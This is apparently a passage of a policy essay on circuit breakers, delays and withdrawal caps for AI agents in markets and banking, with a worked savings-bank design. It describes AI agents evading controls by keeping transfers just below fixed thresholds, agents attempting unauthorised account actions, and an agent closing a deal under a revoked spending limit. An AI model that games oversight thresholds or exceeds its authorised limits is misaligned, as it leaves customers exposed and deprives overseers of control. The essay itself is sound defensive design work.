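| What it does | Raises costs, limits rates, then pauses the system | Delays, limits or pauses actions | Makes unwanted behaviour impossible or less rewarding |
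| Main gap | Few tested thresholds | No enforcer on the open internet | Can't guarantee how agents will behave |

In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed circuit breakers that act in stages. The triggers include volatility, a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of resources, and a jump in how fast agents create new tools. The mildest response makes transactions more expensive or limits the request rate for particular agents or one part of the market. The strongest response pauses all non-essential activity.

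Normal rates are hard to establish while the technology is changing. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, the share of tools on Model Context Protocol servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6 to 62 per cent in about a year. A threshold for AI-made tools based on data from early 2025 would soon have been useless.

Tomašev and colleagues would let normal operation resume after a full pause once someone had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. This avoids restarting with the same fault but doesn't limit how long the pause lasts. Stopping an agent also requires finding the tasks it has handed to other agents, because those tasks will otherwise continue.

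They also suggest small taxes on interactions between agents, to discourage floods of requests, and a fee for adding repetitive material to a shared database. An agent whose text was 95 per cent redundant would pay a high fee, because its copies make searches slower and less accurate for everyone else. They acknowledge that the taxes have drawbacks. One may be that they discourage useful requests too, as the Milan stock exchange's charge on messages reduced useful orders.

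The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* for the Australian government in August 2026. The report recommends a mandatory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting market action. It also recommends that platforms monitor the whole agent population for signs that many agents are acting alike, such as mass switching between sellers, and limit or pause activity when this happens.

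The delay needs more care than the framework gives it, because too much delay can make price swings grow. When the framework's shopping agents all move to the cheapest seller and sellers respond by raising their prices, their corrections overshoot. Suppose the agents and sellers together correct a price gap at a rate of 0.5 per hour, and respond after one hour. The product of rate and delay is 0.5, so the swings fade. Requiring three more hours of delay would raise the product to 2, above the 1.57 at which swings start to grow.

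A clearance period gives owners time to cancel a deal before it becomes final. The framework describes a purchasing agent that checks its $20,000 spending limit only once, at the start of a negotiation lasting several days. Its owner then cuts the limit to $10,000, but the agent closes the deal using the old limit. Such an agent could also miss a halt, so the platform has to check for one when a deal closes.

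Inverso and colleagues would start earlier, with the market's basic rules. Their July 2026 paper separates what a designer can prove about those rules from what depends on the agents. A designer can prove that trades always follow the priority rules. Whether agents race or delay strategically depends on what the rules reward, and whether the market is stable depends on both the rules and the agents. Similarly, the designer of a damping mechanism could prove that no payment leaves after a halt begins, but not that agents won't rush to pay just before it.

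### What has been tested

The simplest parts of a damping system are already in use. Agent frameworks limit turns and spending, and payment companies can recognise purchases by agents. Most of the other evidence is about failures rather than remedies. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites GovSim, a set of simulations in which groups of language models shared a renewable resource such as a fishery. With neutral instructions, the models usually used it up quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available. This result is a reason to want quotas, but it doesn't show how large they should be.

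Wang and Saxena tested their freeze as a remedy, but only on one simulated share. Nobody appears to have tested staged breakers on a platform where agents do many kinds of work, or a halt across several platforms. The infrastructure for monitoring agents across the open internet doesn't exist yet. Tomašev and colleagues say many of their measures still need to be developed in practice, and Inverso and colleagues offer an argument without experiments.

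### Where regulators stood in late 2026

In June, Breeden raised market-wide circuit breakers and kill switches as a question to explore through simulations, not as a plan. She also said that it was unlikely to be realistic for a person to approve every agent action, and that existing rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind.

Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve warned in a speech in Milan on November 16, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (Barr, 2026), that a bank run could develop within minutes if agents noticed a better interest rate or a sign of trouble and moved customers' deposits at once. Large banks had already seen agents attempt unauthorised actions in retail accounts, according to the Hong Kong newspaper report *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (信報財經新聞, 2026). Barr called for checks that the customer has agreed to the specific action,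 technical limits on what agents can do, and constraints based on both rules and values. Bot Mutiny's *Federal Reserve Governor Warns Agents Could Speed Up Bank Runs* (2026) adds that banks can't always verify who an agent is or what its customer has permitted. The evidence is banks' own reports, with no count of the accounts affected.

Bill Foster, a member of Congress, had told banking regulators in June that they were not prepared for such a run. He said that with AI agents, Silicon Valley Bank could have failed in seconds instead of hours, according to Banking Dive. But the experts quoted in Crosman (2026), *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, think such runs are unlikely for now because of technical hurdles and depositors' inertia. Inertia is weak protection in the long run, though, because the main selling point of a savings agent is that it overcomes inertia.

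In June, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities internationally, published a consultation, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Financial Stability Board, 2026). It "strongly" encouraged firms' boards to consider safeguards for AI agents, according to Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). Its 12 practices cover governance, the management of AI systems over their lifetime, cyber risk and outside suppliers (TechInformed, 2026, *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*). The FSB released its final report in October, also with 12 practices (Lai, 2026, *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*). The practices are not binding, and they mainly address how each institution manages its own AI, which leaves open who would stop a loop between institutions.

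Firms that trade on exchanges already have firmer duties. Since 2018, EU rules have required algorithmic trading firms to block orders above set values and volumes, limit how many messages they send, and have a kill function that can immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders. In the United States, the SEC's market access rule requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear erroneous. Such controls are meant to prevent losses like Knight Capital's in 2012, when faulty software cost the firm more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

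These duties apply to an AI trading agent as they do to any other trading program, but not to an agent that shops or manages savings. They also apply to each firm separately, so forty accounts that run on one model could each send orders of an acceptable size and still cause a crash together.

### A worked design for savings agents

Suppose a bank has $10 billion in deposits, and 500,000 customers let agents manage $2.5 billion of that money. The bank can pay out $1.5 billion immediately and needs four hours to borrow more against its bonds. If every agent moved its customer's savings within minutes, the bank would be $1 billion short, although it could have paid everyone within four hours.

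Withdrawals can set off two feedback loops. When a bank loses deposits to a rival with a better rate, it can raise its own rate and win some back, which corrects the loss. But if agents treat withdrawals as a sign of trouble, each withdrawal causes more. The damping mechanism is meant for this second loop.

As its signal, the bank measures the money agents move out minus the money they bring in over each ten-minute period. This is harder to fake than news or social media posts because faking it requires moving real money.

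**Threshold.** The bank sets aside $500 million for card payments and withdrawals that people make themselves. That leaves $1 billion for agents over the four hours, or about $42 million every ten minutes, so the upper threshold is $40 million. The lower threshold is $20 million, above the $12 million that left in the busiest ten minutes of the previous year. The lower threshold also requires withdrawals from at least 1,000 customers, so that one large depositor can't trigger it. The upper threshold has no such condition, because the cash can run out no matter how few customers withdraw it.

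**Action.** At the lower threshold, the bank asks customers to confirm any agent transfer above $1,000, which is close to the consent check Barr wants. At the upper threshold, it limits agent transfers to $40 million every ten minutes, so moving the full $2.5 billion would take over ten hours. It divides each $40 million equally among waiting customers, because if it divided the money in proportion to requests, agents would request more than they needed, as retailers do when they expect rationing.

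Customers can still make transfers themselves, and agents can still pay bills. The safer way to allow bill payments is to exempt payments to landlords, utilities and others the customer has paid before, but not transfers to the customer's own accounts elsewhere. If the first $2,000 per customer were exempt instead, 500,000 customers could withdraw $1 billion, which is all the cash available for agents.

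**Operator.** The bank's payment software applies the limit automatically, since every withdrawal already passes through it. The banking regulator sets the formula in advance for all banks and receives an alert at the lower threshold. A bank that refused to return deposits would face legal trouble. The limit therefore applies only to withdrawals made through agents, and customers agree to it when they give an agent access.

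The bank doubles the cap once new requests have stayed below $20 million per ten minutes for half an hour, and removes it after another half hour below that level. Requests more than an hour old expire, so agents have to decide again using current information. The cap ends after 24 hours unless the regulator publicly extends it.

The design could fail in several ways:

- An agent that logs in with the customer's password looks like the customer and escapes the limit. Banks would have to give agents separate credentials and watch for logins that behave like software.
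- Thousands of confirmation requests could start the panic they are meant to slow. If the bank asked a few randomly chosen customers to confirm transfers every day, a request would be less alarming.
- Agents with money at similar banks may take the limit as a warning and leave those banks too. The regulator should watch outflows at all of them.
- If agents come to manage twice as much money, the busiest ordinary ten minutes could reach $24 million, and a rival's rate rise would trigger the lower threshold. Raising the upper threshold to match would be unsafe, because the bank has no more cash than before. It would need to hold more.
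- If the bank is insolvent, buying time doesn't help. Customers at the front of the queue leave with all their money, and uninsured customers behind them bear larger losses, so the regulator has to close the bank quickly.

Before using such a limit, a bank could test it on a few years of past transfers to count false alarms, then rehearse a bank run with real agents and simulated money.

### Agents that learn to stay under the threshold

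Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to keep their activity just below any fixed threshold, for instance by spreading out a burst of transactions. No one has to program this, because an agent that learns from results will find that transfers of a certain size go through and larger ones don't. Aldridge, An and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* that agents that keep learning are also difficult to validate by traditional methods.

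Agents could move $19 million every ten minutes without triggering the savings limit, and their customers' $2.5 billion would be gone in 22 hours. A second threshold of $300 million over 24 hours would extend that to more than eight days.

Tomašev and colleagues would keep trigger conditions secret, as would the Gradient Institute. Secrecy makes sense for signs of manipulation, which agents could otherwise learn to hide, but less sense for a limit based on what the system can safely handle. If the bank can meet withdrawals of $300 million a day, agents that carefully stay below that figure are doing what the designer wants. A secret limit would also prevent customers from planning and make abuse by the operator harder to spot.

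### Users with urgent tasks

A pause may interrupt an agent that is paying for someone's medicine or rebooking a cancelled flight. Tomašev and colleagues would exempt essential activity, but if owners can label their own agents' tasks, they will label most of them essential. The exemption should depend on something the platform can check, such as the type of payment or who receives it.

Stopping an agent halfway can do more harm than letting it finish. If it has cancelled one flight but not yet booked another, the platform should let it complete the booking but block new tasks. The platform should slow agents down before stopping them, and owners need a way to take over manually. Damping will still harm some users. An operator can estimate this harm from past activity and compare it with the damage from the failures it hopes to prevent.

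### Platforms without limits

Owners who dislike a limit can take their agents elsewhere. Tomašev and colleagues warn that careful agents may lose business to careless ones because safety checks take time and computing power. They suggest safety certificates that customers would pay extra for. The Gradient Institute is sceptical of voluntary restraint where agents share a resource, because those that hold back leave more for the others.

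A limit is easier to avoid when agents can reach the same thing another way. A bank's limit on withdrawals is hard to avoid once savings are deposited, because they can leave only through that bank. Customers could choose a bank without a limit beforehand, so the regulator should apply the rule to all banks. A shopping agent can switch marketplaces in seconds, so a limit on shopping agents would work better at the payment network, if other networks had a similar rule.

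### Power over the switch

An online marketplace that also sells its own products could slow rival sellers' agents and call it damping. A bank also has an interest in making withdrawals difficult. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that effective governance needs some central infrastructure, and that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could take control of it and disable the safeguards or use them against others.

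Decentralising control would make capture harder, but could leave nobody able to act in time. A better option is to split the power. In the savings design, the regulator writes the rule, software applies it, and the limit expires unless the regulator extends it in public. The operator should also record every use and let an independent auditor compare the records with the rule, including any secret triggers. The authority to slow agents for a day should not include the authority to take their owners' money or ban them. An owner who thinks the operator acted unfairly should be able to appeal to someone else.
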